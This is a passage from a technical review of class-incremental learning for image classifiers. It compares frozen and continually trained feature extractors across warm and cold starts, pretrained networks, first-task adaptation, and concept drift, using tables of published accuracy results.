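The potential is an upper limit, because the co-observation effect may explain part of the gap. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more images, since 50 classes have five times as many images as ten.

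A small first task makes adaptation more valuable but also harder to do safely. Magistri and colleagues ran EFC++ on the same ten tasks of five classes in the same order, once after training on 50 other classes and once from random weights. In the run from random weights, the features changed more, and the true means of old classes moved further from the stored ones. EFC++'s correction of the stored means after each task was also less effective.

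### The same methods from both starts

The next table shows final accuracy in per cent for methods that store no images. The warm start has a first task of 50 classes and then ten tasks of five, and each cold start has ten equal tasks. Magistri and colleagues trained every method the same way on the first task and averaged the results over five class orders. R-DFCIL trains a generator to produce artificial images of old classes and replays them alongside a distillation loss.

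| Method | CIFAR-100, warm | CIFAR-100, cold | Tiny-ImageNet, cold | 100 ImageNet classes, cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeCAM (frozen) | 62.1 | 37.6 | 30.8 | 35.5 |
| FeTrIL (frozen) | 56.8 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 36.2 |
| SSRE (feature distillation) | 57.5 | 30.4 | 22.9 | 25.4 |
| PASS (feature distillation) | 53.4 | 30.5 | 24.1 | 26.4 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 20.7 | 32.8 | 26.1 | 37.7 |
| R-DFCIL | 52.2 | 42.1 | 35.5 | 42.3 |
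| EFC++ | 62.2 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

On CIFAR-100, FeCAM and EFC++ tie in the warm start and finish ten points apart in the cold start. Despite the tie, at the end of the warm sequence FeCAM is better at recognising the 50 original classes, while EFC++ is better at recognising the classes added later.

R-DFCIL trails all four rigid methods in the warm start but beats them all in the cold start. Learning without Forgetting even scores higher from a cold start than from a warm one. Its only record of the old classes is the previous network, so in the warm start it probably forgets many of the 50 classes that make up half of the test.

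The pattern holds on larger datasets. The table below gives the final accuracy of EFC++ minus that of the frozen FeCAM, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Warm, 10 steps | Warm, 20 steps | Cold, 10 steps | Cold, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | −1.2 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.9 | −0.3 | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 1.6 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 14.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 0.4 | −0.9 | 8.6 | 10.2 |

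In the warm starts, continuing to train the feature extractor raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points and sometimes lowered it. In the cold starts, it raised accuracy by at least 6.7 points. A first task can also be large in absolute terms and still be too small. In the ten-step cold start on ImageNet-1K (last row), the first task has 100 classes and about 130,000 images, more than twice as many images as the whole CIFAR-100 training set. FeCAM still finished at 36.2%, against 44.7% for EFC++.

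### Do rigid methods fall below Learning without Forgetting?

Magistri and colleagues write that most of the rigid methods do worse in cold start than Learning without Forgetting, even though the rigid methods use stored class means to keep the classifier up to date. This would be surprising if it held in general, because Learning without Forgetting is one of the oldest and simplest methods in the comparison.

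With ten tasks, the claim holds for final accuracy in eight of twelve comparisons. The two feature-distillation methods, PASS and SSRE, score below Learning without Forgetting on all three of the smaller datasets. The two frozen methods score below it only on the 100 ImageNet classes, and beat it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. With twenty tasks, the rigid methods score below it in only two of twelve comparisons, both on the ImageNet classes.

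The claim holds up better under average incremental accuracy, in eleven of twelve comparisons at ten tasks and six of twelve at twenty. This measure gives more weight to early stages, before a network trained with Learning without Forgetting has forgotten much.

In *Data-Free Reservoir Features for Efficient Long-Horizon Cold-Start Continual Learning*, Jučas and Pan (2026) tuned each method separately for each dataset and number of tasks. In their ten-task results, PASS, FeTrIL and FeCAM all finished above Learning without Forgetting on all three datasets. This comparison is a poor test of rigidity because the methods also use different classifiers. When Magistri and colleagues gave logit and feature distillation the same classifier, logit distillation finished about a point lower. The gap between FeCAM and EFC++ is much better evidence that rigidity hurts after a small first task.

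### Methods that store old images

The size of the first task also affects how methods that replay old images rank. Li and colleagues, whose expansion method resembles DER, compared it with several distillation methods on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images. Among the distillation methods, PODNet did best when training began with 50 classes and worst when it began with 5, 10 or 20. With ten classes per task and a ResNet-34, its final accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 49.9% for LUCIR and 51.2% for iCaRL. PODNet also came last with two other architectures. On ImageNet, PODNet and LUCIR did relatively poorly when the first task had few classes.

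Both methods distil features, so this fits the argument about rigidity. Some of the weakness may come from tuning, since Douillard and colleagues developed PODNet on sequences that start with 50 classes. A weaker distillation loss might have worked better with smaller first tasks.

Other results are more mixed. Masana and colleagues found that methods with stored images generally improved when the first task grew from 10 to 50 classes, probably because the larger task gives more diverse features to preserve. *Class-incremental Learning with Rectified Feature-Graph Preservation* (2020) proposes constraining the relations between features. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, its method led from a cold start but only matched LUCIR when starting from 50 classes. On ImageNet, it led by a large margin from 50 classes but did not beat the best methods from a cold start.

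*A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022), the paper that introduced MEMO, tests the effect of first-task size most directly. A preliminary experiment on CIFAR-100 used first tasks of 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 or 50 classes, then either froze MEMO's shared lower layers or kept training them. Training them worked better with 10 initial classes, freezing them worked better with 50, and the two strategies performed about equally at around 20.

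This also helps explain Kim and Han's results with partial-DER, where freezing the shared layers after 500 ImageNet classes improved the features. The crossing point probably doesn't carry over to other settings. It depends on the dataset, on how many classes follow, and on freezing only the lower layers. Freezing an upper layer would presumably need a larger first task.

### When the first task has one or two classes

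If only the size of the first task mattered, frozen methods should fall further behind as it shrinks. Jučas and Pan tested this by splitting CIFAR-100 into 10, 20, 50 or 100 equal tasks, so the first task has as few as one class. The table shows final accuracy in per cent. DS-AL freezes the extractor after the first task and computes its classifier directly with a formula.

| Classes per task | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
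|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFC++ | 52.7 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 16.4 |
| DS-AL (frozen) | 41.8 | 34.9 | 25.8 | 15.0 |
| FeCAM (frozen) | 33.1 | 23.1 | 21.0 | 13.9 |
| PASS (feature distillation) | 36.8 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 15.5 |

EFC++'s lead over DS-AL shrinks from eleven points to about one. Splitting the classes into more tasks makes the first task smaller, which hurts the frozen methods, but it also gives the plastic methods more steps to forget. In a test with 500 tasks of two ImageNet classes each, EFC++ could not recognise any images from the first task after about 30 tasks. Small first tasks therefore favour plastic methods only while the sequence is short enough for them to control the drift.

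Jučas and Pan's method, CIRCLE, avoids both problems by never training its feature extractor. It passes image patches through fixed random networks that scan the image in four directions. The classifier needs only each class's mean and one covariance matrix shared by all classes, which it can compute from running sums. Because sums don't depend on the order of the images, CIRCLE reaches about 45.3% however the classes are split. That is seven points below EFC++ with ten tasks, but 29 points above it with a hundred.

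They also put the same kind of classifier on ResNet-18s with random weights, which reached 31.0%. FeCAM did worse than this when the first task had five classes, and all four frozen methods they tested did worse when it had two. The random version combines several networks, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, it suggests that training on two classes and then freezing can leave features that are no better than random ones.

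### Is a warm start more realistic?

One could reply that cold starts are artificial, because nobody would deploy a wildlife classifier that recognizes only two species. A real system begins with a trained model, and Masana and colleagues compare the 50-class start to that situation. On this view, the warm-start results are the ones that matter in practice, and in those results freezing does almost no harm.

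A good starting network reduces the need for plasticity, and FeCAM's results are good evidence for this. If the sequence is short and the later classes resemble the first ones, freezing the network is also simpler and takes less computation.

But the usual warm start is also especially favourable. The later classes come from the same dataset as the first ones and have the same kind of images, so the starting features may suit them better than they would suit the new classes a deployed system meets. The sequences are also short. In Magistri and colleagues' warm starts, the number of classes grows to only 2 or 2.5 times its initial size. If a system started with 50 classes and grew to 500, the original classes would make up a tenth of the final test, the same share as in a cold start with ten tasks. Its features would still be better than those learned from a few classes, but strong performance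 on the original 50 would do much less to hide poor learning of the other 450.

Users of a warm-started model would also care about the new classes, since those are the reason for updating it. A frozen and a plastic method with the same overall accuracy are not equally good for this purpose, as a comparison of FeCAM and EFC++ shows. Reporting accuracy separately on the original and added classes would show the difference without requiring a benchmark other than the warm start.

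Recent work still tends to report both protocols. *TAP* (2026) keeps a pretrained CLIP network frozen and tests it on ten equally sized tasks and on sequences that start with half of the classes. Developers may not know in advance which protocol their system will resemble. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* therefore suggests that a model should automatically determine which layers to freeze.

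## Does a pretrained network make freezing harmless?

A network pretrained on a large outside dataset is an extreme case of a warm start, because it has learned from millions of images before the first task arrives. Much recent class-incremental work starts from such a network, usually ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that has about 84 million weights and turns an image into 768 features. It is usually pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 classes.

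In the experiments so far, frozen networks did badly because their features came from too few classes. A pretrained network may already have the features that new classes need, and further training can damage them. *Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) compared freezing with continued fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 in twenty tasks. Fine-tuning did better than freezing on new classes but worse on old ones. This is the same trade-off as without pretraining, although the frozen network starts from much better features.

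### Class means on an untouched network

The simplest frozen method is again the nearest-mean rule, which here requires no training. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (Janson, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a ViT-B/16 that had never trained on the target data. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, it reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for L2P, which keeps the network frozen but learns a pool of prompts (short trainable vectors added to the input). Fine-tuning the same pretrained network ended at 33.6%, and joint training at 90.9%.

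Freezing the features did not by itself ensure high accuracy. When Janson and colleagues trained an ordinary linear layer task by task on the same frozen features, final accuracy was only 17.7%, 66 points lower than with the class means. This difference comes entirely from the classifier.

Zhou and colleagues found that class means also did well on other datasets. They beat DualPrompt, a successor to L2P, by 20 points on the CUB-200 bird species and by about 7 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet-trained networks tend to misclassify. The older methods did not benefit much from pretraining. On 200 classes of ObjectNet, another set of difficult photographs, DER reached 23.2% and LUCIR 25.9% from a pretrained ViT, compared with 51.1% for class means. Neither DER nor LUCIR stored old images in this test, as both normally do.

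Some of this success reflects the choice of benchmark. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned many everyday objects and animals, so a high score on similar classes is little evidence that it could learn something unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues consider it meaningless to test such networks on ImageNet and propose ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two more varied collections instead. Even on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in other styles, Janson and colleagues reached only 55.6% using class means, against 61.6% for L2P and 79.1% for joint training.

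### Solving for the classifier directly

A class mean ignores how features vary together, so it can make good features look poor. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, keep the extractor frozen and replace the nearest-mean rule with a regression that they can solve exactly:

1. They draw a matrix W of random numbers with 768 rows and 10,000 columns and never train it.
2. For each training image with features f, they compute h = ReLU(fᵀW), a list of 10,000 numbers in which every negative value becomes zero.
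3. They add the product hhᵀ to a running matrix G, and add h to a running sum c for the image's class.
4. After each task, they choose a small constant λ on held-out data and compute the inverse of G + λI.
5. A test image's score for class y is hᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹c_y, and the highest score wins.

The inverse in the last step corrects for directions in which all classes have similar features. On ImageNet-R, this correction raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75% without the random projection.

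The random projection makes new combinations of features available. Suppose wolves have the features (1, 1) in summer and (−1, −1) in winter, while foxes have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the nearest-mean rule cannot separate the classes. A linear classifier cannot separate them either. Projecting the features onto (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and setting negative results to zero (a ReLU) turns wolves into (2, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 2, 0, 0) and foxes into (0, 0, 2, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 2), so their means differ. Random directions separate the classes less cleanly, so the method needs thousands of them. Without the ReLU, the projection gave no improvement at any size.

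G and the class sums do not depend on the order of the images, so the final classifier is the same as if all the data had arrived at once. The method stores nothing else from the older images. G has 100 million entries, more than the network has weights, but the method needs it only during training.

Other analytic methods use the same regression, including DS-AL, which performed well with very small first tasks. A common version updates the inverse directly and corrects the old classifier in proportion to its errors on the new images. *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this exactness requires a frozen extractor. If a later task changed the extractor, the stored matrix would describe features that the network no longer computes.

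The table shows the final accuracy of McDonnell and colleagues' method when each benchmark is split into ten tasks, or five for VTAB. VTAB mixes five very different datasets, OmniBenchmark combines classes from many kinds of images, and Cars contains car models. The third column shows accuracy with an added step that trains a small number of extra weights on the first task only.

| | Class means, untouched network | Regression, untouched network | Regression, adapted on first task | Joint fine-tuning |
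|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| CUB-200 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| VTAB | 88.4 | 92.2 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.1 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3 | 58.2 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Cars | 37.7 | 66.0 | 77.5 | 86.9 |

On CUB-200 and VTAB, a network that never trained on the target data comes within two points of joint fine-tuning, so freezing does almost no harm there. On Cars, class means trail joint fine-tuning by 49 points, but only part of that gap reflects a shortage of features, because the better classifier closes 28 points without changing the network. Adapting on the first task closes another 11 or 12, and about nine remain.

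### Images unlike the pretraining data

The strongest evidence against freezing comes from images that look nothing like the pretraining photographs. *First Session Adaptation* (Panos, Kobe and colleagues, 2023) starts from an EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-1K. Every version in the table uses a classifier that accounts for feature covariance, so the weakness of plain class means does not distort the comparison. Light adaptation trains only 20,500 added weights, which scale and shift the network's internal activations. Full adaptation trains all the weights. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the dSprites task is to name the location of a simple drawn shape.

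| Final accuracy (%) | Frozen | Light adaptation, first task | Full adaptation, first task | Light adaptation, all classes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORe50 (household objects) | 82.6 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 88.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 78.2 |
| Letters | 68.4 | 79.7 | 78.4 | 85.2 |
| Cars | 43.3 | 55.9 | 50.3 | 67.3 |
| Aircraft models | 41.3 | 55.9 | 50.8 | 67.5 |
| SVHN | 39.9 | 75.9 | 71.3 | 93.1 |
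| dSprites, location | 20.6 | 76.9 | 91.5 | 98.5 |

A frozen network scores 6 points lower on household objects than one adapted to all classes at once, but 53 points lower on house numbers and 78 lower on shape locations. The last result makes sense, since a network can learn to name objects wherever they appear without keeping precise information about position.

A much larger pretrained network did not remove the problem. In a version of the test with few training images, Panos and colleagues compared the small adapted network, with about 4 million weights, with a frozen ConvNeXt that had 348 million weights and more pretraining data. The frozen network was much more accurate on CIFAR-100 (87.1% to 70.9%) but less accurate on SVHN (43.6% to 51.3%) and dSprites (13.6% to 35.7%). The distance between a dataset's features and those of ImageNet images, computed without labels, roughly predicted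 how much adaptation would help.

*Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) constructs an extreme counterexample in which pretrained features prevent correct classification.

### Adapting once, on the first task

First-session adaptation is a compromise between freezing and continued training. The network trains on the first task, usually through a few added weights, and then stays frozen while the classifier learns new classes. This moves the features towards the new kind of image while keeping stored class means or matrices up to date.

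In the tests by Panos and colleagues, light adaptation in one session raised accuracy by an average of 19.9 points over the seven datasets, about two thirds of the 30.6 points gained by adapting to all the classes at once. The choice of first classes mattered little on CIFAR-100. Final accuracy was 66.1% when the first ten classes were sea animals, 66.2% when they were household devices and furniture, and 67.9% when they were vehicles, compared with 57.4% for the frozen network.

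Zhou and colleagues adapted a ViT during the first one, two, three and up to all ten tasks of CIFAR-100, and stopping after the first gave the best result. This does not rule out a benefit from adapting on later tasks, because the experiment left the old classes' stored means unchanged while the features moved. Any benefit from further learning was therefore combined with the damage from outdated means. EFC++ corrects for that movement when it trains from scratch, and a fairer test would include a similar correction.

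The opposite risk is that the network adapts too closely to a small first task. The table above shows a mild case on CIFAR-100, where full adaptation on ten classes ended five points below the frozen network. To guard against this, Zhou and colleagues' method, APER, joins the adapted network's features to the original network's, so that information lost in adaptation is still available. The best versions of APER beat a class-mean classifier on the original network by 1.0 to 9.8 points in final accuracy on six of their seven datasets and tied with it on CUB-200.

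### A fall from 91% to 3%

Zhao and colleagues report a much worse failure. They adapted a ViT-B/16 on the first task in several ways, froze it and used an analytic classifier for all later classes. LoRA and adapters both add small trainable parts to a frozen network. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank, to an existing weight matrix. An adapter compresses a layer's input through a narrow layer and then expands it again. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

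| Adaptation on the first task | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | ImageNet-R, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 84.6 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Prompts | 71.3 | 48.1 | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 90.6 | 3.4 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Adapters | 90.8 | 89.4 | 77.8 | 76.2 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the LoRA result as a collapse in long sequences and conclude that features specialised on the first task cannot cover distant later ones. The length of the sequence is probably not the cause, because the extractor cannot change after the first task. The first task also shrinks, from ten classes and 5,000 images in the shorter CIFAR-100 run to five classes and 2,500 images in the longer one. ImageNet-R has 200 classes, so even its twenty-task version starts with ten, and LoRA worked well there.

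The average accuracy also suggests that the LoRA network failed almost as soon as the second group of classes arrived. It averaged 19.8% over twenty tasks and ended at 3.4%, while a classifier that recognised only five classes at every stage would average 18% and end at 5%.

A test of different LoRA ranks weakens the explanation based on specialisation. In the same twenty-task run, rank 16 reached 88.9%, well above the frozen network, while ranks 4, 8 and 32 all ended at about 16%. If the first task overspecialised the features in proportion to the freedom LoRA allowed, accuracy should not recover at a single rank in the middle. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures partly to underfitting and partly to overfitting, and they give no spread across runs for this test. Unstable training on a very small first task could produce the same pattern. The result is good evidence that first-session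 adaptation can go badly wrong when the first task has five classes, but weak evidence that the approach as a whole fails, because adapters lost only 1.4 points in the same setting.

### Separating the pretraining from the method

A strong pretrained network can make a mediocre incremental method look good. To separate their effects, Petit, Soumm and colleagues (2023) ran 1,248 experiments in *An Analysis of Initial Training Strategies for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning*, combining 13 ways of training the initial network, three incremental algorithms, 16 datasets and two ways of dividing the classes. They then fitted a regression to the results. The table gives each factor's partial η², its share of the variation that the other factors don't explain.

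| Outcome | Initial training | Dataset | Incremental algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average incremental accuracy | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| The same, for equal accuracy on the first task | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Average forgetting | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

Initial training mattered most for accuracy, and the algorithm mattered most for forgetting. In the middle row, the algorithm mattered more than initial training, but that row holds accuracy on the first task equal. Better pretraining works largely by raising that accuracy, so the comparison removes much of its benefit. The first row is more relevant to someone choosing a system to build.

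The three algorithms give only a narrow test of plasticity. FeTrIL and DSLDA freeze the extractor, while BSIL keeps training it under LUCIR's feature distillation and scored 16 points lower on average. The algorithm's effect on accuracy is therefore mostly the gap between BSIL, the only plastic method, and the two frozen ones.

With DSLDA, adapting the network on the first task raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 with supervised pretraining from 61.4% to 65.3%, but lowered that of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, from 75.7% to 45.9%. Petit and colleagues trained the network's last layers directly instead of adding adapters, which may explain why the transformer's accuracy fell so much. Pretraining did not always help either, since a ResNet trained from scratch on the first classes did better than a frozen pretrained network on a dataset of 1,000 people's faces.

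Feillet, Popescu and Hudelot (2025), in *A Reality Check on Pre-training for Exemplar-free Class-Incremental Learning*, compare only frozen methods, so plasticity does not vary. They test the same four classifiers on features from different sources, including networks trained on the first classes alone, networks trained on those classes plus 1,000 artificial or ImageNet classes, and large pretrained networks. When networks were trained only on the first classes, a training method designed to produce more transferable features generally helped the more elaborate classifiers but sharply reduced the accuracy of classification by class means. A low score for class means is therefore poor evidence that the features are inadequate.

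### One small module for every task

Adding small trainable modules to a frozen pretrained network leaves a smaller-scale trade-off between learning new tasks and retaining old ones, because the modules still have to learn from each task. A single module trained on every task can forget, and methods that limit its updates restrict what it can learn. Training a module on the first task and then freezing it is first-session adaptation. Adding a new module for each task and freezing the old ones is expansion in the style of DER.

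Expanding a model with LoRA adds far fewer weights than DER, which adds a whole network. With 768 features and rank 10, one LoRA addition has 15,360 weights, compared with about 590,000 in the matrix it modifies.

Zhao, Liu and Liu (2026) use this design in *Dynamic LoRA-Experts and Prototype-Ensemble Matching for Class-Incremental Learning*. For each task, they copy the previous LoRA module, train the copy on the new classes and freeze it. For each class, they also store a vector that joins its average features from the untouched network with those from an adapted one. At test time, the nearest stored vector determines which module processes the image.

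Freezing the old modules protects them completely, but the system has to predict which module to use for each image. If it picks the right module for 92% of images and that module then picks the right class for 98% of them, overall accuracy is only about 90%. No module learns to separate its own classes from those of other tasks, so some forgetting remains because images are sent to the wrong module. The method reaches 93.4% on CIFAR-100, 0.8 points more than EASE, which trains a separate adapter for each task. On CUB-200 it beats EASE by 2.1 points.

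The comparison by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues lets us check whether modules that keep learning beat a frozen network. It includes three methods from 2025 that train small modules throughout the sequence. SD-LoRA and CL-LoRA use low-rank modules, and TUNA combines adapters for individual tasks with a shared one. LoRanPAC, also from 2025, builds on RanPAC's regression. The table shows final accuracy, and the last column gives the average over twelve combinations of dataset and sequence length.

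| | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 40 tasks | Aircraft, 20 tasks | Cars, 20 tasks | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-LoRA | 82.3 | 63.3 | 23.8 | 35.5 | 57.0 |
| CL-LoRA | 84.9 | 73.5 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 67.3 |
| TUNA | 90.4 | 75.6 | 47.5 | 54.1 | 75.3 |
| RanPAC | 86.4 | 71.7 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 77.6 |
| LoRanPAC | 90.3 | 73.4 | 59.3 | 70.2 | 79.6 |

The RanPAC row probably describes a network with no adaptation, because its scores on ImageNet-R and Cars are close to those McDonnell and colleagues report for the unadapted network and hardly change with the number of tasks. If so, on average a frozen network beats all three methods that keep learning, and its lead is largest on aircraft and cars, where freezing should hurt most.

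RanPAC's lead over TUNA does not show that frozen features are better, because the methods also use different classifiers. On Cars, McDonnell and colleagues gained more than 24 points by replacing class means with a regression on the same features, even without the random projection. That gain is larger than RanPAC's 13-point lead over TUNA. The comparison does not include the module-based methods with an analytic classifier, which would show what the continued training contributes.

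Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also propose a method, VILA, which averages 85.1%. It joins features from a ViT that adapts on the first task to features from a frozen CLIP network, and uses CLIP's knowledge of the class names. The CLIP features come from more pretraining, so the gain does not depend on learning more from the later tasks. The researchers acknowledge that freezing the ViT after the first task assumes that later images come from a similar domain.

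## What happens when classes already learned change their appearance?

Freezing a network after its first task assumes that later images resemble earlier ones. The standard benchmarks contain no concept drift, so preserving old features may reduce accuracy on new classes, but those features never become outdated for the old classes.

Suppose drift occurs because the wildlife reserve replaces its daytime cameras with infrared ones. Wolves now appear as pale shapes on a dark background, so the network has to relearn a class it already knew. Every method that limits change relies on some record of how wolves used to look, and the new cameras make that record outdated.

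### How each kind of protection becomes outdated

The two-feature network from earlier has weight vectors (1, 0) for wolf and (−1, 0) for bicycle. Daytime wolves have the features (2, 0) and bicycles (−2, 0). If infrared wolves have the features (−1, 0), they score −1 for wolf and 1 for bicycle, so the network gives them only a 12% probability of being wolves.

A stored copy of this network is a bad teacher for infrared wolves. If the student trains on the correct label and on logit distillation with T = 1 and weight λ, the sum of the two losses is lowest when its probability for wolf is

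q = (1 + λp) / (1 + λ)

where p is the teacher's probability. With p = 12%, q is 56% for λ = 1 and 21% for λ = 9. In the latter case the student still answers "bicycle", and neither longer training nor more labelled photographs would change that. For daytime wolves the same formula does no harm, because the teacher is right about them.

Feature distillation pulls the features of infrared wolves toward (−1, 0). With a distillation weight of 1 and a fixed classifier, they move only to about (−0.34, 0), where the classifier assigns them a 34% probability of being wolves.

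In the one-weight example, a parameter penalty of 9 let a weight move only 10% of the way to its new optimum. This restraint protects accuracy on daytime wolves, which helps on a standard benchmark but not if the cameras have permanently switched to infrared. MAS can recompute its importances from unlabelled infrared photographs, but its penalty still pulls the weights towards their old values.

Expansion can help, because a new branch can learn infrared wolves from scratch. But the frozen branch still outputs (−1, 0) for them, so the classifier has to learn to override that output. DER's auxiliary loss doesn't help with this, since it gives wolves and bicycles the same label, "old".

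Exemplars also become outdated, and simple rules for replacing them can be slow. In *Incremental Learning In Online Scenario*, He, Mao and colleagues (2020) keep a running average of each old class's features. A new image enters the memory only if it lies closer to this average than every stored image does. After 500 daytime photographs and 100 infrared ones, the average has moved only a sixth of the way towards the infrared photographs, so the rule would reject most of the infrared images the network now needs.

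This assumes that the old appearance no longer occurs. If half the reserve keeps its daytime cameras, the network needs both sets of features, so the old ones still need some protection.

### When the label changes and the image does not

Drift can also change the correct label for an image. Korycki and Krawczyk (2021), in *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift*, simulated a user who likes some kinds of pictures and dislikes others. The network received one kind at a time and learned only "like" or "dislike". After every three or four steps, the user's opinion of two earlier kinds reversed.

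The experiments compared several ways of choosing which old images to replay when training a small classifier on top of a pretrained feature extractor. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy as a fraction of the accuracy of a network retrained on all the data after every step.

| Memory | Opinions never change | Opinions change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Keeps the oldest images | 0.91 | 0.56 |
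| Always admits new images | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Separate memory for each cluster of similar images | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| The same, with clusters that can change their label | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Keeping the oldest images helped a great deal when opinions were stable, but when opinions changed it was slightly worse than having no memory, both here and on the house numbers of SVHN.

Korycki and Krawczyk's method, in the last row, records the labels of up to 100 recent images near each cluster. If most of them disagree with the cluster's label, the method switches the label. It also replays clusters with mixed labels less often. A cluster whose recent labels split 60 to 40 enters a training batch with 66% probability, and one whose labels split evenly never does.

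### Scrambled images and refreshed memories

In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues tested changes in appearance by building drifting versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. At certain tasks, all the classes learned so far return with altered images, alongside the new classes. Blur and one kind of noise changed the images too little to matter, so they used the harshest alteration they tried, a permutation that scrambles the image, which is a much more drastic change than a new camera would cause.

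They compared three responses to drift. The first is ordinary replay with no adaptation. The second, Adaptive Memory Realignment (AMR), checks each returning class for drift by comparing how uncertain a separate pretrained network is about the stored and incoming images. For example, if 80% of the stored images but only 30% of the incoming ones fall below some level of uncertainty, the test statistic is at least 0.5. When the statistic is large enough, AMR replaces the stored images of that class with new labelled ones. The third response, full relearning, retrains the network on all labelled images from the changed classes.

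The study covers five replay methods. Plain replay only mixes stored images into training. ER-ACE changes the classification loss so that new classes disturb old ones less. Dark Experience Replay++ also distils class scores that the network produced earlier. SER makes the network agree with an older copy of itself, and CLS-ER uses two extra copies that it updates slowly. The table shows final accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 5,000 stored images.

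| | No drift | Four drifts, no adaptation | Four drifts, refreshed memory | Four drifts, full relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 22.9 | 11.0 | 24.1 | 22.1 |
| ER-ACE | 32.4 | 9.8 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 30.9 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 24.4 |
| SER | 36.2 | 11.0 | 20.9 | 25.3 |
| CLS-ER | 32.8 | 12.8 | 26.8 | 26.5 |

Without drift, the four elaborate methods were 8 to 13 percentage points more accurate than plain replay. After four drifts without adaptation, all five methods had accuracies between 10% and 13%, so the four had lost almost all of that advantage. Accuracy was low throughout partly because the experiments didn't use data augmentation, which would have disturbed the drift detector.

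The size of the drop is hard to interpret because Ashrafee and colleagues describe the unadapted baseline only as replay without an adaptation mechanism and do not say whether it trains on the scrambled images. If it does not, much of the drop comes from never having learned the new appearance, and less of it from an outdated memory.

Refreshing the memory recovered about as much accuracy as full relearning and needed far fewer labels. Neither result measures recovery exactly, because drift also brings the old classes back into training. For example, on CIFAR-10 with one drift and 5,000 stored images, plain replay reached 73.9% with a refreshed memory, compared with 66.2% without drift.

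The results also hint that an old teacher can hinder adaptation. Averaged over eight settings (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with two memory sizes and two numbers of drifts), refreshed memory ended 0.3 points above full relearning for plain replay, 0.8 above for CLS-ER and 0.5 below for ER-ACE. It ended 2.2 points below for Dark Experience Replay++ and 4.5 below for SER. Those two methods imitate earlier outputs, which new images in the memory do not automatically correct, while the extra copies in CLS-ER keep following the current network. This evidence is weak because the gap for Dark Experience Replay++ ranged from 9.2 points below to 5.0 above.

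The Tiny-ImageNet results add little evidence, since no method exceeded 17% accuracy there even without drift. With 500 stored images and four drifts, refreshing the memory lowered accuracy for three of the five methods.

### Do larger memories make drift worse?

Ashrafee and colleagues report that larger memories worsen the effect of drift. They reason that a network with a small memory forgets more and so depends less on outdated features.

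For plain replay on CIFAR-10, one drift lowered accuracy by 2.0 points with 500 stored images (34.4% to 32.4%) and by 18.6 points with 5,000 (66.2% to 47.6%). The network with the larger memory was still 15 points more accurate after the drift. A network at 34% on ten classes has little accuracy to lose, so a smaller drop doesn't show that it adapted better.

The larger memory gave higher accuracy after drift in 32 of 40 comparisons across all four datasets, five methods and two numbers of drifts. SER accounts for four of the eight exceptions, including both of its comparisons on CIFAR-100. A larger memory of outdated images is therefore usually better than a small one, although drift removes much of its benefit.

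### What the gradient argument proves

To explain why outdated exemplars slow learning, Ashrafee and colleagues compare two gradients. G_new is the average gradient on new images of a changed class, and G_old is the average gradient on its old images. If AMR has replaced a fraction α of the stored images, the network trains on

G = (1 + α) G_new + (1 − α) G_old

The argument measures harm by the cosine of the angle between G and G_new. The table works this out for gradients of equal length.

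| Angle between old and new gradients | No images replaced | Half replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 150° | 0.26 | 0.97 |

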